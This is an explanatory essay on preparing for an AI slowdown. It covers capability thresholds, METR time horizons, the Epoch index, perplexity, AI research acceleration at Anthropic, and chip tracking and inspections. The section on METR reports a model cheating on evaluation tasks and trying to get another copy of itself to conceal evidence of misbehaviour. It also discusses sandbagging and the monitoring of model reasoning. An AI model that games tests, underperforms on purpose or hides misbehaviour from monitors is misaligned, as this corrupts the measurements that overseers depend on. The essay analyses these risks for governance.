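In mid-June, the US Commerce Department cited national security in a letter to Anthropic barring all foreign nationals from using its newest models, including the company's own non-citizen employees. By that evening, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Frosst, Cohere's co-founder, had long warned customers that a company or a country could turn off their access. Cohere, which sells models that customers run on their own premises, received a surge of enquiries. It profits from this fear, but the British government was also worried enough to start assessing what losing access to American models would cost.

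In an exchange with Amodei in August, Sacks wrote that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Chip tracking could centralise it further. Anyone can now download an open model and run it on their own machines, and the developer can't cut them off or watch what they do. Barnett has suggested that governments could require new chips to prove their location before they will work. A government that controlled this check might use it to disable the chips in a university, an opposition party or an allied country's data centre. Barnett's suggestion that small buyers should use cloud services instead of owning chips would leave even fewer people with machines of their own.

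Some supporters of preparation share this fear. Fist, Khan and their colleagues, for example, reject any measure that would create a regulatory apparatus someone is likely to misuse.

One reply is that governments already have dangerous powers. The Commerce Department cut off worldwide access to two frontier models without any of the new tools, so refusing to build those tools won't keep governments from interfering. A more precise tool might have let officials stop the use that worried them without affecting other users.

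But the bluntness of the June order was also a protection. It cut off every customer at once, so everybody noticed, and the department reversed it within three weeks. A more precise tool would be easier to use well but also to abuse, because officials who could quietly disable a few hundred chips might do it more often and meet less resistance.

Even if nobody ever slows down, a government could abuse the tools built to prepare for a slowdown. The risk depends on the tool. A capability test gives officials knowledge about a model but no control over anyone's computer. A register of large data centres tells them where to send inspectors, and could help them harass an owner they dislike. A chip that needs official approval to keep working gives them direct control. Governments could get many of the benefits of tracking from a register that covers only large clusters and can't switch anything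 off, although it would miss chips that an owner hid.

### A government that doesn't want to slow down

The Trump administration has shown little interest in these tools. Sacks calls Amodei's proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. He predicts that models would wait in line for approval while China, which wouldn't adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. According to Clubic, Trump wrote on social media that the government already has considerable criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that whoever masters AI wins. He has also opposed letting the industry regulate itself.

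All this makes the tools less likely to be useful soon, though it doesn't show that a slowdown would be unwise. Suppose there is only a one-in-four chance that the government would use them if restraint became necessary. At r = 20%, the average benefit of having them then falls from 8 to 2. That still exceeds the cost of 1, but it leaves little margin for misuse. The June order adds to this concern because it suggests that a government can refuse to slow AI for safety yet be willing to cut off access for other reasons.

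Supporters can answer that the tools would outlast this administration, and that a president might change his mind after a worse incident than the one at Hugging Face and would then have to work with whatever already existed. This is a good reason to start on tools that take years to build, but later presidents could use them too, including ones whom today's supporters wouldn't trust with them.

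## Can capabilities be measured well enough to trigger restraint?

Capability tests are harder to abuse than chip controls. But a government that wants to slow AI at a certain level of ability needs tests good enough to show when a developer has reached it. A developer that reaches this level, called a capability threshold, must stop or add safeguards.

The measure behind a threshold should be comparable across companies, because otherwise each company will prefer whichever test keeps it under the limit. It should be hard for both companies and models to game. It should also change before the danger arrives, and the threshold has to be set well below the dangerous level to leave time to respond. If a measure doubles every four months and officials need eight months to respond, they have to start when it reaches a quarter of the dangerous level.

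### METR's time horizon

METR, one of the two groups that studied the Hugging Face agents, publishes the best-known measure, a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and defines it as the time people typically take to finish tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The researchers gave the same tasks, mostly in software, to models and to people with relevant expertise, and timed the people.

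METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve starts near 100% success for tasks that people finish in seconds and falls towards zero for very long ones. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, H is the time horizon, and k controls how steeply the curve falls. When t equals H, p is one half. If H is 16 hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

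The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% bar shows nothing about reliability. Reliability matters to a company that wants to replace an engineer, but it matters less for a trigger for restraint, because someone who wants to break into a computer system can keep trying. On the curve above, the model has a 10% chance of completing a task that takes a person 144 hours. Ten independent attempts would give it a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, so 50% may be too high a bar for triggering restraint.

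Cheating is a bigger problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts.

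| Cheating counts as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No attempt at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The numbers are so far apart because they depend on how cheating is counted. If a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats, its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if METR discards them and 70% if they count as successes. Results on long tasks determine the far end of the curve, so a change like this can move the horizon a great deal. When METR discarded Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks.

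None of the three methods is obviously right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheats as failures can understate its ability. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for answers it got by cheating, although finding a flaw in a test is also a skill, and a dangerous one if the model uses it against someone's servers. METR considers none of the numbers robust, and it relied partly on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Under a 48-hour limit, Sol would have passed or failed depending on how cheats were counted, so a regulator would have to choose the counting rule before seeing any results.

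The result also depends on the harness, the software through which a model runs commands and sees the results. METR thinks that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have got different numbers for the same model. OpenAI had given METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Testers could run every model twice, once in a standard harness and once in its developer's, and apply the limit to the higher score. Scores from the standard harness could be compared across companies, and scores from the developer's harness would come closer to what the model can do.

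### When models outgrow the tests

A test can also become too easy. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left little evidence about the limit of its ability.

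Adding harder tasks, the obvious remedy, is expensive because METR measures difficulty by timing people. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, or $480,000 in wages at $150 an hour. If horizons keep doubling, the next set will cost twice as much.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

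These additions partly answer the writer Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which complains that METR's original tasks were unrealistic because a computer could score all of them, none involved working with other agents, and very few punished mistakes. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people, and that they were too similar to its own staff. If those people were unusually fast or slow, every model's horizon would be off in the same direction. This possibility makes it hard to say what a 16-hour horizon means in an ordinary workplace, but it affects comparisons between companies less. Tasks that need human graders are more realistic, though two companies' graders may disagree on what counts as a useful evaluation.

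### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also do badly on a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A company could train a model to sandbag so that it stays under a limit, or the model could do so unprompted if it worked out that people would restrict it after a high score.

In the summer of 2025, METR checked OpenAI's GPT-5 for strategic underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed the reasoning GPT-5 wrote during its tests, which helped METR conclude that such underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. Such checks work only while models write down what they are really doing, which may not last. A year later, METR saw Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR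 was reassured that these incidents were easy to spot. It would worry more if a future model showed fewer of them, because that model might have learned to hide them.

The AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning a suspect model on AI research tasks, which means training it a little further and rewarding success. If the model already has the ability, its scores should jump after very little training. Automated auditors would also review the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. Outside testers rarely get enough access for this. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had ten business days, five tasks and a connection to the finished model. An embedded evaluator could do much more. But fine-tuning works best on tasks a computer can grade, so it would help less with tests of judgement.

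### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way to depend less on any single test is to combine many. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which turns scores on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one number per model. A plain average wouldn't work because different models have taken different benchmarks, and 60% on a hard one may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Epoch instead estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark at the same time. It looks for the values that best match all the known scores, on the assumption that a model's score on a benchmark is about

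1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones.

For example, suppose a is 0.1 and two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 73% on the first and 27% on the second. If one model has taken only the easier benchmark and another only the harder one, and both scored 50%, they get capabilities of 140 and 160. Epoch can compare these two models even though they have no test in common, because other models have taken both benchmarks and Epoch can use their scores to estimate how much harder the second one is.

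Gaming one benchmark has less effect on an index that combines many, and a benchmark that has become too easy does little harm as long as harder ones remain. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that regulators use something like the ECI, with added private benchmarks that companies can't train on and perhaps a focus on risky abilities such as AI research. That focus would help because a model with an ordinary overall score could still be exceptionally good at hacking.

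Whoever chooses the benchmarks influences the result. Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, doesn't match Epoch's, and Benjamin Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives his best guess, which is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have focused their training. It warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

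An index is also better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. A ban on models that score above 170 needs only a correct ranking, but a law that allows ten points of progress a year also relies on the assumption that the step from 150 to 160 matters as much as the step from 160 to 170. Nobody has shown that it does, and any claim that progress has doubled in speed depends on the same assumption.

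### Measures of AI research automation

The July letter was about AI systems that automate AI research, so the most direct trigger would be a measure of that automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks are not enough. Most benchmarks test software engineering and leave out other work, such as deciding which ideas to pursue, and a system that scores highly may not make a real team much more productive. The researchers want companies to track how their staff spend their time, how many researchers they employ, where AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert human oversight. They also want companies to compare how much AI is speeding up safety research with how much it is speeding up everything else. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

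Any one of these figures can mislead. Capital's share of research spending, also on the list, should rise as machines replace people. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on staff and $4 billion on compute has a capital share of 80%. That share would rise to 89% if AI let the laboratory halve its staff budget, but it would rise by the same amount if the laboratory kept all its staff and the price of compute doubled. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together for this kind of reason.

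Anthropic's safety policy already includes a threshold of this kind, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which means roughly a doubling in the pace of progress. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up its work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

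Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where he calls the situation "rather grim". But it depends on what has to double. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI has therefore multiplied the pace by

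2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

Anthropic has crossed the threshold if the overall pace must double, but not if AI alone must double it. Neither answer is certain, because METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times.

The estimate also depends on which models METR includes. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. A trigger based on released models could therefore come months late.

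Staff surveys are a poor substitute for this kind of data. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts even an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, if that means AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. Employees may also correctly judge how much AI speeds up their own tasks but misjudge how much it speeds up the company. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

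There are other reasons to be careful with the twofold figure. METR says that AECI covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam says that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

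Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This worry is reasonable, but a rival or a foreign government is unlikely to slow down because of evidence it can't see. Giving several evaluators confidential access would be a better basis for triggering restraint.

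### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

A doubling in pace doesn't mean that AI progress now sustains itself. In a simple model, each unit of progress that people make improves the AI systems enough for them to add g units of their own. Those g units improve the systems further and lead to g² more, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

1 / (1 − g).

When g is 0.5, progress stays twice as fast as it would be without AI, and when g is 0.9, it is ten times as fast. If g reaches 1, the speedup has no limit. METR's finding is therefore compatible with a process well short of sustaining itself, but g could rise as models improve. A trigger should ideally follow g, which is much harder to observe than the pace of progress.

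AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this.

An earlier METR experiment suggests how far AI still had to go in speeding up the training of language models. Volunteers compete to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible, and METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem and calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports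 horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. These numbers are probably out of date because Anthropic and OpenAI have since built stronger models, but the method usefully puts computing costs and human labour on one scale.

Using data that OpenAI and Google published on real work inside the companies, Naam calculates that their AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people four hours. Naam also finds that the length of real-world tasks OpenAI's systems can complete at that success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would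 predict.

Part of the gap depends on whose working time is measured, because METR's tasks take a generally skilled programmer much longer than an expert in the particular field, perhaps ten times as long. The slow growth could also be misleading, because researchers who trust their AI systems more may give them harder jobs, which keeps the success rate down even as the systems improve. Still, Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat a horizon of several hours on a benchmark as several hours of independent research. They are less reassuring about the pace of progress, since many short pieces of help could add up to a large speed-up.

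### Perplexity

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no tasks at all, as a basis for limits that all developers would share. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that the best guide to a model's underlying ability is how well it predicts text after pretraining. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

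perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If a model gives four one-token words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the natural logarithms of those probabilities add up to −4.16. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives 1.04, and the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.83. This means the predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.83 equally likely words. Perfect predictions would give a perplexity of 1.

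OpenAI reports the log-perplexity, the number before the last step, which would be 1.04 here. On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

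A company can measure perplexity before the later stages of training, so a limit on it could take effect early. A perplexity limit would also account for improvements from better methods on the same hardware, which a limit on training compute would miss. But nobody knows which dangers correspond to which score. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear where they did, and he doesn't know what will appear next. A limit of 0.70 could therefore trigger a pause to investigate, but the model might already be dangerous by then.

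Perplexity is difficult to compare across laboratories because they divide text into tokens differently. In the example above, the model gave the four-word passage a probability of 1/64. If another company's system treated the passage as two tokens and gave it the same probability, its perplexity would be the square root of 64, or 8. The two models predict the passage equally well, but one scores 2.83 and the other 8.

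Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the model's total uncertainty about a text, in bits, by the text's length in bytes. If a model gives a 24-byte passage a probability of 1/64, its uncertainty is six bits, so it scores 0.25 however the company splits the passage into tokens. Microsoft has already compared one of its models directly with OpenAI's. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had OpenAI's permission to use the text.

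Measuring models in bits per byte still requires choosing which text to test them on. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, and a company that trains on more code of that kind would score better without being better at anything else. If OpenAI published that code, others could train on it. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text and run the tests.

Perplexity also doesn't capture what a model gains by reasoning at run time, because it measures how well the model predicts the next token of existing text. A reasoning model does better on hard problems by writing out many intermediate steps before it answers, which doesn't improve its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they were almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time, and companies close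 to the limit could work on reasoning instead.

No one knows how low the score can go either, because some text is unpredictable even in principle. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but only an eighth if it is zero. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test uses a small amount of text.

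Pachocki concedes most of these weaknesses and wants limits to use other measurements too. He has not said what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). Mowshowitz says Anthropic prefers capability tests but has not named a specific test.

### Setting a trigger with imperfect measures

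Combining measures helps, but regulators have to decide how. Suppose two tests make independent errors, and each catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. If either test can start a slowdown, they catch 96% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 36% of harmless ones. If both tests must flag a model, the false alarm rate falls to 4%, but the tests catch only 64% of dangerous models.

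A sensible compromise would be to let either test trigger an independent investigation with access to unreleased models, but require stronger evidence for a slowdown. The investigators would still have to finish in time. The tests should also fail for different reasons. METR's original time horizon and Anthropic's index both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can check, so both could easily be wrong at the same time. Perplexity and METR's new tests of judgement would add more information than another coding benchmark.

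The AI Futures Project has also proposed a rule that needs no capability score. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, a much stricter version of Anthropic's 14-day rule. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, but they could check a date more easily than a time horizon. The rule would also become more restrictive as progress sped up. A nine-month-old model has about three-fifths of a new model's time horizon if horizons double every year, but only about a fifth if they double every four months.

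## Can advanced chips be counted and located?

Governments can enforce a limit on AI development only against people whose hardware they know about. Barnett estimates that a frontier training run uses 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. Governments therefore need to be confident that nobody has secretly gathered that many, but they don't need to account for every AI chip in the world.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026, *How to Catch a GPU*) think governments could steer almost all new chips into monitored data centres, because so few companies can make them. Finding chips that somebody has already hidden is harder. It will get harder still if a dangerous model comes to need fewer chips, because a small data centre looks much like any other building.

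### From the factory to the data centre

A lithography machine prints an AI chip's circuits on a silicon wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. The finished chips go into servers and on to buyers worldwide.

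| Stage | What somebody could record | What the record could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Where each EUV machine is | How many AI chips it helps to make |
| Fabrication | Wafers made for each chip designer | A designer acting for somebody else |
| Memory and packaging | Memory sold and chips finished | Stockpiled memory |
| Sale | Serial numbers and buyers | Later resale |
| Installation | Serial numbers at each address | Chips that leave after the count |

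Inspectors can compare records from different stages of production. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of memory, and the three memory manufacturers report selling 80 million stacks in a year, enough for 10 million chips. If the packaging plants report packaging only 9.5 million chips, four million stacks are unaccounted for, and somebody may have built 500,000 chips without reporting them. The missing memory might also be faulty or sitting in a warehouse, but inspectors would know which companies to ask.

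Counting chips isn't enough if the factory doesn't know its real customer. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 addresses this problem. Certain advanced chips now need an export licence for any destination if the US government has neither approved nor authorised their designer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

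As a last resort, governments could also stop the production of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few factories make them. They also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. Once every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to do only one search for the old ones.

Any chips the register misses will become a smaller share of the total, but they can still train the same models until they wear out. If the register misses one million of the world's 20 million chips, and the total doubles every year, the missed chips' share will fall from 5% to about 0.6% in three years.

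### Who has the chips now

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

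Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The data centres Epoch has identified house only about three million chips, or 15% of the total. Epoch used public sources and earlier research to find likely sites, then confirmed the details with building permits, company documents and satellite images. It looked only for large, visible facilities, so a government with inspectors and legal powers should be able to find many more.

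Even a very good estimate could miss a secret project. A 1% error in a count of 20.2 million chips is 202,000, enough for two of the largest training runs that Barnett describes. Epoch's figures are useful for comparing the computing power of large companies, but a government can't use them to show that nobody is hiding a cluster.

Satellite images can reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the bottom of Barnett's range. Someone could split that many chips across ten smaller buildings. Training one model across them would be harder, though researchers are working on ways to do it.

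Governments can also require owners to report their chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Inspectors can check one figure against the other. If an owner declares 2,000 chips at a site that draws 10 megawatts, inspectors should ask what else is using the electricity.

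### How many chips smugglers have moved

The US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That was enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

Smuggled chip sales go unreported, so estimates of the total have to be extrapolated from evidence such as court cases, resale offers and gaps between sales and known installations. Criminal cases suggest that the trade is large. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, an opinion piece, cites $2.5 billion made from smuggled chip sales. At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, that would be about 62,000 chips, or 14% of the larger estimate. This makes a total in the hundreds of thousands plausible but can't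 confirm it, because nobody knows what share of the trade investigators have found.

The estimated 450,000 smuggled chips are only about 2% of Epoch's worldwide total, but they would matter a great deal to an agreement that limits training because they could supply four runs of 100,000 GPUs each. They would be much less useful for such runs if smugglers had scattered them among hundreds of buyers, and a count of smuggled chips doesn't show whether anyone has gathered them in one place.

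### Timing a signal

One way to catch smuggling after a sale is to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. The server can then use the signature to identify the chip and the time to calculate the farthest away it could be.

If a signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy

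d ≤ vt / 2.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, the chip is within about 1,000 km. But an owner who wanted to cheat might use a radio link, which is faster than fibre. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so even then the chip must be within about 1,500 km. A regulator who expects cheating should use this larger distance.

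Suppose the server is in Singapore and a company says its chip is in Malaysia. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China at either speed. A reply after 25 milliseconds shows very little, because the chip might be in China or on a congested network in Kuala Lumpur. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer.

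The server also has to be in the right place. A reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 300 km from the server. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that replies that quickly to a server there could still be in China. Regulators can narrow down the location by timing the same chip's replies to several servers.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, finds this method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. The institute thinks chip companies could soon add it to chips with software alone. If so, they might also be able to add it to some chips they have already sold, provided those chips can sign messages and their owners install the software.

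A valid reply doesn't reveal which building the chip is in, who is renting it or what it is computing. A customer in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will pass every location check. The method also assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's secret key. A thief with the key could put it on a computer near the server, and that computer would reply in the chip's place.

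Some chips won't respond at all, for example because they are in a shipping crate or unplugged for repairs. Suppose that 2% of a million registered chips are unresponsive in a given week and that smugglers have taken 1,000 of those 20,000. An inspector who investigated unresponsive chips at random would have to check about 20 to find one smuggled chip. A deadline would help, such as requiring owners to show an inspector any chip that has been unresponsive for a month.

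### Inspections and signed statements

A physical inspection can show that a particular chip is in a particular building. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares physical inspections with timing signals and video inspections. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but an owner could stage them or fake them with AI. The paper suggests combining the methods, so that a suspicious delay in the timing signals leads to a video call or a visit.

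Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If an owner has secretly removed 5% of the chips at a large site, and an inspector asks to see 60 serial numbers chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

If only 0.5% of the chips are missing, the chance of detection falls to 26%. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.5% is 500, so an owner could take a few hundred from each of many sites and probably avoid detection for a while. Repeated visits would gradually raise the chance of detection.

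Inspections depend on surprise, because an owner who knows the date can bring the chips back in time. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) raises this objection to a bill that would allow "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. She draws a comparison with nuclear inspections. She says she has no legal experience, but this objection doesn't depend on legal expertise.

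Attestation, a signed statement from the company, is the cheapest method. It makes lying riskier for a company with assets in the United States and a reputation to protect, but has much less effect on a front company that can disappear after one sale.

Timing checks and inspections differ greatly in cost. IAPS estimates that a software-only timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. If inspectors visited 500 foreign sites twice a year at $20,000 a visit, inspections would cost $20 million a year. The inspection figures are invented, but a gap like this would be a reason to use the timing system on every chip and save visits for random samples and suspicious cases. The timing system can't replace visits, because somebody still has to find out why a chip has stopped responding.

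### What the United States requires

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop buyers from diverting exported chips to China. The original text, *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The version that a House committee approved on 26 March 2026 allows a year and gives the department more choice of mechanism. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. Depending on what the department chose, an exporter might be able to comply without any signal from the chip itself.

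The Congressional Budget Office expects the work to need ten more government employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Ten people could oversee a system that companies run, but they couldn't visit hundreds of data centres as well.

By early December the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. It would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Senate had included it and two other chip measures in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, according to unnamed people quoted by Eastland, the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed agreed to keep them in the final version. Congress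 had not yet released or passed that version, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The other two measures deal with sales. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the best chips the government has let Nvidia sell there. It would also try to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Trump administration had worked with lawmakers on some of these provisions but had not endorsed the bills.

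Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects to putting the Chip Security Act into the defence bill. The institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that doing so is preventing a proper debate about the act. Much of the practical argument will probably move to the Commerce Department, which would have to choose the method.

### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in response to the technical proposals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises Foster's interview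 with MIT Technology Review, adds that the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about it.

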